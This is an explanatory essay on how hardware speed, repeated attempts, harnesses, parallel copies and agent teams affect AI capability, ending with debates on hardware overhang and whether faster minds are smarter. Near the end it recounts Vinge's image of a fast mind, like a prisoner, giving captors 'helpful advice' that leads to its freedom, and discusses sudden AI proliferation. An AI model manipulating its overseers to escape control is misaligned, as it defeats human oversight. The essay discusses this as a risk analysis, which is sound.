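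DeepSeek-R1's accuracy may have dropped with longer answers partly because a model that has become confused may write more. Results from the same study's logic puzzles suggest this. Several models improved or showed no clear trend when Gema and colleagues asked them to reason for longer, but most models' longer answers were less accurate when the models chose the length themselves. Confusion is a less likely explanation for Claude Opus 4's drop, which also appeared when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

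Gema and colleagues designed these questions to bring out the problem, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. Training can also change the pattern. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio question-answering model whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps and penalised unnecessary ones, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

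### Repeated attempts with a checker

Running a model several times helps most when something can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one succeeds about 40% of the time. A chip ten times as fast could make those ten attempts in the time the old one needed for one.

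| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A user can't tell from a 5% test score which row applies. The model might have a 5% chance on every question, or it might always solve the same 5% of questions and never the rest, in which case repeating the test wouldn't help. Real models are somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have solved about eleven across both runs.

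Counting a problem as solved when either run got it right also makes sense only if someone can tell which run was right. A checker that makes mistakes can ruin the method. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Among 100,000 attempts, it would accept about 100 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts would therefore be wrong about 91% of the time. Faster hardware would produce that answer sooner but wouldn't make it more likely to be correct.

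Mathematics has unusually good ways to check answers. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its software can verify every step of a proof written in it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model could solve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. The checking program ran separately from the model and accepted a proof only if it settled exactly the original statement without extra assumptions.

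Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had programming tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

A billing error produced a small test of a larger budget. The software charged for Astra's work at an older model's prices, about half of Astra's, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In that run, Astra solved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the official score. Nearly doubling the budget therefore led to one more solution, although Astra paced its work by a budget display that was also wrong.

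Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. This table combines them with the original run.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
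| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

Conjecture 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that it can be.

Astra solved five conjectures altogether for more than $220,000, compared with two for roughly $20,000 in the benchmark run, or two and a half times as many for about eleven times the money. Some of the $220,000 went to solving conjectures 74 and 126 again, which a user who wanted only new results would not have paid for. A few failures also don't show whether a conjecture needs more attempts or is one the model would never solve. If Astra had a 5% chance per attempt of solving one of the 56 unsolved conjectures, three attempts would all fail 86% of the time.

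Translating a proof into Lean for the checker also costs money, so a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before finishing the translation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines proved a known result that was missing from Lean's library.

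According to the web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page does not give the cost of those proofs, so they don't show whether the solutions were due to a better model or a larger budget.

An existing model may be able to solve a problem long before anyone finds out. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open problem that two people first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve. Epoch AI then tried other models with its own software, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 also solved it at least some of the time.

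### Voting without a checker

Most questions have no checker like Lean. A common substitute is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent answer, which works only if the right answer comes up most often. In the example with a 5% success rate, this method would succeed if the wrong answers were all different. But if one wrong answer came up 30% of the time, asking more times would make that answer more likely to be chosen.

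Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a version of voting that continues until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability:

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches the correct answer 77% of the time. With a required lead of ten, that rises to 98%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the figures are 23% and 2%.

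Meyerson and colleagues tested an AI system on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move in a separate request that described only the current position, discarded badly formatted replies, and took a vote among the remaining replies before going on. The system made every move correctly, and a fairly small model without long reasoning was enough.

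A model that gets 99% of single moves right has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. By this formula, if errors are independent, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake to 99%. This takes only a little more than four requests per move.

The models in the Apple study failed at about eight disks partly because of how they had to answer. Different software running the same kind of model used extra computing to produce an error-free solution thousands of times as long. People had to supply that software, including how it divided the puzzle into single moves.

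Independent errors are a strong assumption, and it does not hold in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from the Apple study, in which the player swaps two rows of *n* pieces by sliding and jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but there were a few that a particular model got wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of puzzles with *n* = 16 but none with *n* = 15, which required such a move.

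Pushkin and Abbé got past these moves by changing the request when the votes disagreed. Their program then asked the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and counted votes for the current move across those longer answers. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. After this change, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with *n* = 15. Different models had difficulty with different moves, so combining votes from several models might also have helped.

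### Tools and the software around the model

A model that uses tools writes a command, other software runs it, and the output becomes part of the text that the model reads next. The model can use an ordinary program for exact, repetitive work, such as the Tower of Hanoi program in Lawsen's test. A faster AI chip shortens the time the model spends writing commands but not the time the tools take.

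A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* saw no value in running the models of the time much faster, because they would go badly wrong or get stuck in a loop within minutes. Newer models can keep working for much longer. Astra's proof of conjecture 571 took 41 hours of work, so a faster machine could now save a day or more on this kind of task.

How well a model uses such a long session depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes it information, stores what it writes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much the harness matters. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

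ARC Prize uses a simple harness so that it can compare models from different companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this harness held back the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

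OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and replaced the text with a summary when it grew too long, which developers call compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from September 2026 on non-public games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context management (retained reasoning and compaction). ARC Prize tested six reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

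| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's context management | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The weights were the same in every row, and the better harness always cost less. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens overall with OpenAI's context management. The gain therefore can't have come from extra calculation. With the standard harness, Astra was losing information it had already worked out, and a faster chip would only have let it work out the same things again sooner.

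Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Reasoning still affected scores in the standard harness, but more of it didn't always help, since the low setting scored half as much as no reasoning. In OpenAI's harness, there was almost nothing left to gain from reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to reason.

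ARC Prize treats the score from the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and believes that a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is more informative about what it can do. TNW found that many reports, including one of its own, had compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large and came from a better model.

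OpenAI's settings might not help another company's model as much. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so its harness restored the conditions Astra was trained for. The settings also matter mainly in long tasks, because a model that answers one short question has no earlier reasoning to lose.

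## Running many copies on spare hardware

A model answering one question can't make good use of thousands of chips, because it generates its tokens one after another. The owner of a large machine can instead load the same weights onto many groups of chips and run a separate copy of the model on each group. The machine that trained a model can run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more computation than answering a question.

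### Estimating the number of copies

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, while generating a token takes about 2*N*. The same machines could therefore generate about 6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens in the time training took. The size of the model cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more operations both to train and to run.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same machines could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run about 116,000 copies at once.

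Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, derived the same formula and applied it to a much larger training run. He imagined a developer using 10²¹ FLOP per second for a year, about a quarter of what he took to be the world's supply of AI chips. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this would train a model with about 11 trillion parameters. The forum user devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, started from the cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips on which Meta had trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and assumed each chip could generate 2,000 tokens a second.

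| Estimate | Tokens per second, all copies | Tokens per second, one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens in 90 days | 5.8 million | 50 | 116,000 |
| Finnveden | 23 million | 50 | about 500,000 |
| devrandom | 48 million | 40 | 1.2 million |

The last figure is high mainly because Meta's cluster was large for a model of this size. At 40% of peak speed, 24,000 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. Meta was also training a much larger model at the time.

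### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that chips are as busy generating text as they are in training, but memory limits usually keep them less busy. If they were a fifth as busy, the estimate would fall from 116,000 copies to about 23,000. Memory also complicates devrandom's estimate. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes and doesn't fit on one H100, so the owner would have to use fewer bits per weight or spread each copy over several chips.

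Each copy also needs computation to read text, about 2*N* operations for each new token. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, usually with tools) that reads ten tokens for every one it writes therefore needs about eleven times the computation the formula gives. Long texts add further work in the attention step, which the formula leaves out.

A more capable model may need much more compute for each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a developer could run "millions" of copies of a newly trained model. But if the model needs 100 times as much inference-time compute for each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same point. A developer would probably also want to keep some chips for experiments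 and training the next model.

Finnveden mentions that storing weights with fewer bits or training a smaller model to imitate the large one would raise the number of copies. Training small models on far more text than Chinchilla's rule suggests also raises the number for a given training time, because it increases *D*.

### When copies add capability

Copies help with separate jobs. If one copy takes an hour to check a contract, a thousand copies can check a thousand contracts in that hour. The group can meet a deadline that one copy would miss, which is a gain in capability, although no copy understands contracts any better. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* assumes this kind of work in an example where doubling the compute for running a model doubles both the number of copies and the output.

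Copies help less when each step depends on the one before, as Amdahl's law implies. They can also waste time by duplicating each other's work. Suppose a hundred copies each choose one of a hundred equally promising leads at random. The chance that no copy chooses a particular lead is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so on average the copies investigate only about 63 leads. Identical copies might do even worse, because they tend to prefer the same leads.

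A coordinator can assign the leads to different copies, but the copies then have to exchange messages, and somebody has to combine the results. If every copy exchanges messages with every other, a hundred copies form 4,950 communicating pairs.

Readers of devrandom's post disagreed about whether it is an advantage for the copies to be identical. Devrandom argued that the copies would easily understand each other's writing, and that a lesson learned by one could reach all the others through a single update to their shared weights. One commenter replied that training a model for one task tends to make it worse at unrelated tasks, so a million specialists could not simply merge what they had learned. Another noted that developers already train single models across thousands of chips that share updates, which suggests that the copies could at least share general lessons. Identical copies would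 still share blind spots, a problem that a team of people with different backgrounds partly avoids.

Much of the argument about running many copies depends on how far numbers can make up for limited ability. Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automated AI researchers could soon outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude. Finnveden similarly expects AI to first overtake people in AI research through sheer volume of mediocre or specialised thinking. He acknowledges that this assumes speed and numbers can replace intelligence. If they can't, people would keep doing most of the useful research until a single model was good enough to do it.

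### Teams of agents compared with one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison by Google and MIT researchers, found that teams of agents did much better than a single agent on one kind of task and much worse on another. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared one agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated with each other, and a mixture of the last two. Each team's combined steps were capped at the same number as the single agent's.

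| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the average score rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a coordinated team. The single agent searched the news and then company filings, and its research was too narrow. The team could look into several subjects at once.

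The planning tasks were to make objects in Minecraft. To build a stone wall, an agent had to look up the recipe, place six blocks in a grid and craft the wall. A coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up steps that a single agent would have spent on the task.

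Teams also tended not to help on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The software results are less certain than the others because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems.

The comparison did not quite equalize compute. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but a single agent could finish early. By their measure of overhead, teams used between 58% and 515% more turns than one agent. This extra work may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis, but in planning they did worse despite it.

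Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled compute more directly by giving one agent and each team the same budget of reasoning tokens. They used questions that require linking several facts, such as finding the river that runs through the birthplace of a film's director. With 500 tokens, one agent averaged 39.0%, two agents that debated averaged 38.0%, and a team that divided the question into parallel parts averaged 34.2%. With only 100 tokens, the debating team averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but no system produced much useful reasoning at that budget. At all larger budgets, one agent was the best or not meaningfully different from the best.

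Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, written *I*, and processing a text cannot add information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

An ideal reader of the whole text can therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models, however, can overlook a fact in a long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams will catch up in those conditions. The inequality doesn't apply when team members collect information that the single agent never had, which may be why teams did well in financial analysis.

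A single agent can sometimes replace a team of agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills came close to a team's performance while using far fewer tokens and taking less time. The agent began to choose the wrong skills when the library grew too large, especially if many skills were similar.

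Running extra copies can make results worse, even on spare hardware, where efficiency may not matter. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two models with about 70 billion parameters on reasoning tasks peaked and then fell sharply as the number of agents grew. Accuracy fell less on knowledge questions. Models with seven or eight billion parameters did not benefit from extra agents.

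These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may coordinate better. The teams were also far smaller than 116,000 copies. A group that large would need a task with many nearly independent parts, or a way of organising the work that these experiments did not test.

### What "hardware overhang" means

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon described a "computing overhang," a scenario in which computing power keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time the software is written, there is enough cheap hardware for AIs to copy themselves until they outnumber people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a hardware overhang and treated it as one reason AI might advance very suddenly, since the hardware to run vast numbers of copies, or to run them very fast, would already exist.

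Writers have since used "overhang" for related situations. LessWrong's reference entry *Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. One example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware became about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms about 43,000 times faster. The chess experiments with Stockfish on old computers measured a similar gap between the hardware people had and the software they ran on it.

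A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, notes that "overhang" has also meant that a trained model takes little compute to run. The copy estimate involves this kind of overhang. It differs from Bostrom's case because the chips were in use for training, rather than unused, and became available when training ended.

### Whether fast development avoids an overhang

Some people worried about dangerous AI have argued that developing AI quickly would be safer. If the most advanced AIs always need a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of very fast ones. Progress would be more gradual, giving society time to adapt. A long delay would instead let unused hardware pile up.

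Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the book's website, they give several reasons for rejecting the argument.

They argue first that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for each generation but fast by evolutionary standards, and other animals had no time to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. As evidence that AI could become much more efficient, they note that a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

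The comparison shows that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not that the first advanced AI could quickly work out how to build it. Supporters of fast development could also reply that such an AI could make these discoveries just as well after a delay, when it would have more hardware to exploit.

The page's next point is harder to answer. If training a model takes more hardware than running it, finishing a training run frees enough hardware to run many copies, however quickly the field has been moving. The copy estimate supports this. A defender could cite Forethought's point about inference-time compute, that a model needing an enormous amount of calculation per task could run only in small numbers at first. Forethought adds that the first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace, which would leave some time to study them. Fast development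 would then have avoided a sudden jump in the number of copies, but only because the model was expensive to run.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a series of smarter AIs would teach people how to make AI safe. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not know how to make them reliably care about what their designers want, so building the next system sooner doesn't solve the problem. Finnveden is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks people could supervise large numbers of mediocre AIs fairly easily, because each would reason in small steps that a person could follow. But he expects the harder problem to arrive soon afterwards, so the easier period is useful mainly if people use the weaker AIs to gain time or do safety research, which is a weak argument for speed.

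Finally, according to the page, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct raises doubts about the argument's premise that hardware would pile up during a delay, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. If AI companies are the main reason more AI chips get built, slowing AI down would also slow the growth in hardware, and the overhang would be smaller. Defenders could answer that demand for games, phones and ordinary computing would still improve chips during a pause. How much a pause would add to the overhang therefore depends on who would keep buying chips and whether those chips could run advanced AI.

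### How much hardware is idle now

Large numbers of suitable chips are unlikely to be unused in 2026, given the reported shortages of chips, memory and power. These shortages are only indirect evidence, however, and can't be used to calculate how much capacity is idle. Chips without electricity also add little usable capacity, because they can't run copies until somebody connects them.

Finnveden based his figure of a quarter of the world's AI chips on the assumption that, if human-level AI existed, companies or governments would want to move that much hardware to it from other work. He wasn't estimating how much hardware is idle. He thought a quarter was probably too high, because many of the chips have too little memory to run a large model efficiently. Home computers with graphics cards may be idle for most of the day, but they have the same memory problem, and splitting a large model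 among many of them over the internet would add a long delay to each token.

Even a chip in constant use may have spare computing power, as in the earlier example of a model writing for a single user. But running more copies on it takes extra memory, so a memory shortage also limits this source of spare capacity.

The hardware for a sudden increase in copies would most plausibly come from chips that are busy with something else. The developer of a new model controls the cluster that trained it and could immediately switch that cluster to running copies. To run many more, the developer would have to outbid other users for their chips, which would probably drive up the price.

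## Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

The owner of spare hardware might prefer one very fast AI to many ordinary ones. Memory speed and steps that must run in order limit how fast a real model can run. If the same mind could run a million times as fast without those limits, it might become more intelligent, or it might only reach the same conclusions sooner. Much of the debate about this uses the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed.

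### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

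He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The dog illustrates his distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Even the weak kind could be dangerous. He compares it to a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning takes about half a minute of the captors' time, and within a few such years the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

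Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the dog against forecasts of runaway growth in machine intelligence. His argument has four premises:

1. Silicon has a significant speed advantage over the brain, and Moore's law doubles it every two years or so. (Walsh takes this premise from his opponents.)
2. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.
3. Intelligence is much more than thinking about a problem faster or longer than someone else.
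4. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and it isn't clear that a higher clock speed could replace them.

Walsh concludes only that speed by itself does not increase intelligence. He agrees that faster computers help people build AI, and in 2016 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that it would then improve itself exponentially. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states his argument more strongly than he did, saying that a dog would never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thought.

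Like Minesweeper, the dog is a single example. It suggests that some minds would plausibly gain little from speed, but it can't show that all would. Premise 4 is also weaker for AI than for people, because a faster machine can shorten an AI's training unless the training depends on slow events in the outside world.

### Speed and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom makes a distinction much like Vinge's. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Humans differ from dogs in quality. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

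Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, human-level AIs design faster computer chips, and each doubling of their speed takes two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Every AI in the series could be as intelligent as the first. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a more intelligent one, which may run no faster. The two explosions could happen together. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop either from going on forever.

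He assumes from the start that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. This is a decision about how to use the word, so it isn't evidence about what a very fast mind could do.

Hutter, an AI researcher, points out that an AI is fast or slow only in relation to its surroundings. He considers what happens when the AI, its surroundings, or both speed up.

| What runs faster | What changes for the AI | Its decisions |
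|---|---|---|
| The AI and its surroundings equally | Nothing, unless it can see an outside clock | The same |
| Only the surroundings | It gets more information for each step of thought | Better informed, but less carefully reasoned |
| Only the AI | It has more time to think about each piece of information | Better reasoned, but less well informed for the amount of thinking |

A chess program on a faster computer belongs in the bottom row, because the game clock still runs at its old speed. If the clock sped up by the same factor, the program would search to the same depth and play the same moves.

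Even in the bottom row, the AI decides better only if its algorithm uses the extra calculation well. Hutter also suspects that any mind can get only so much out of a fixed amount of information. He favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Many environments have deadlines, so speed can be part of intelligence under this definition, whereas Chalmers excludes it. They therefore disagree partly about what the word "intelligence" means. We can avoid that problem by asking which tasks a faster mind could do that it couldn't do before.

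### Yampolskiy's replies

One of Yampolskiy's three replies to Walsh is that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ score. Suppose someone correctly answers 24 of a test's 40 questions in the half-hour allowed, and could answer 32 with unlimited time. Thinking faster would raise the score towards 32 but not above it, because the extra marks come from questions this person could already answer with enough time.

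The Intel 286 example has the same weakness. A faster chip could caption live speech, but with suitable software and enough memory, the 286 could produce the same captions from a recording overnight.

Finally, he points out that nobody has run the dog experiment, and that the argument will stay speculative until somebody can test an accurate simulation of a dog. He thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess after thousands of years of training. This would be a new ability, but it would come from the training as well as the speed, and Vinge's dog had no trainer. A human trainer would be far too slow, because a dog thinking a million times faster than normal would experience eleven and a half days for each second the trainer took. The trainer would have to be a fast program too.

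Yampolskiy supports this possibility with animals that have learned signs and simple arithmetic, and with people who think almost normally despite missing most of their brains. He infers that brain tissue is more general than it looks. He is right that intuition can't settle the matter, but his evidence is too weak to settle it. Those people's brains still developed as human brains, and nobody knows whether a dog's could adapt in the same way.

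*AGI Safety Literature Review* offers two other replies: an AI might have more powerful mental representations than people do, and engineers might one day emulate a human brain in software. Better representations would be an algorithmic improvement, much like Vinge's rewiring. An emulated person could already learn chess, so the dog's limits wouldn't apply. But Chalmers notes that copying a human brain more accurately does not produce anything more intelligent than a human. He expects fast emulations to matter mainly because they could speed up research into better AI.

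### A sped-up dog and a sped-up scientist

Suppose a dog and a scientist both think and act a thousand times faster for a year without aging, so that each experiences a thousand years. The dog learns its surroundings and forms habits, but it can't write anything down, so its nine-hundredth year is probably much like its ninetieth. The scientist can keep notes, learn new fields from books, and write programs for tedious calculations. Each of these makes later problems easier, so the scientist can use the extra time to gain new abilities.

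Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that this kind of accumulation is most of what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh. Many discoveries have to happen in order, so nobody could invent the transistor before somebody had discovered electricity, however many people were working on it. He estimates that a conversation running without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks. A 2013 processor carries out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps a day. Each step is trivial compared with a remark, so the comparison shows how long a computer's chain of reasoning could be but doesn't measure its quality.

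Yudkowsky also thinks that adding more people cannot easily make up for having less time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, and won after four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence for this view.

A language model with fixed weights is somewhere between the dog and the scientist. It can write notes and programs, and longer reasoning sometimes helps it, but its conclusions do not change its weights unless someone retrains it.

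Even a scientist might run out of ideas. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. Yudkowsky similarly writes that speeding up humans would not make them superintelligences, and that some people could probably never understand linear algebra, however much time they had.

A person might get around this limit by simulating a genius by hand, since anyone who can follow simple rules could carry out any computation with unlimited time and paper. Yudkowsky replies that this person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, although the simulated genius would. But the person could copy down the genius's answers, which may be all that matters in practice. The greater difficulty is that somebody would first have to supply the rules for the simulation, and nobody has that software. The method would also be extremely slow. Hutter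 cites estimates that a brain does at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation per second, simulating one second of thought would take 32 million years, or 32 years for someone thinking a million times faster.

How much a sped-up scientist could achieve also depends on the field. Progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking. In astronomy, Yudkowsky writes, doubling everyone's speed of thought would only make them more frustrated, because telescope time is scarce. By Amdahl's law, a chemist who spends half of a project waiting for reactions to finish could at most double its pace by thinking faster.

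Yudkowsky suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics than this suggests, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main limit, they would keep it running, as observatories do. But laboratory staff also prepare samples and repair machines, and faster thinking would not speed up that work. He accepts that people do most of the physical work and expects a fast AI to invest in better instruments and robots. Building these takes much longer than rewriting a program, so the AI might have to wait for some time. He still thinks the wait could seem short to people, since the AI would have the internet, a great deal of existing data, and plenty of time to plan each experiment.

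### Brain size and human evolution

Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than speed in causing an intelligence explosion. He remarks that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. His evidence about hardware comes from brain size, which is more like the number of processors than their speed.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If a larger brain had been enough to turn an ancestor into a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms.

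He then asks why brains grew at all. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves its algorithms so that it can do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little advantage, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and leave more energy for other parts of the body, such as the immune system. But the brains of human ancestors grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, people with more efficient lamps may spend more on lighting in total, because each unit of electricity produces more light.

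A better algorithm also helps more in a larger brain. In a brain the size of a spider's, many of the improvements that led to human intelligence might have brought too little advantage to spread.

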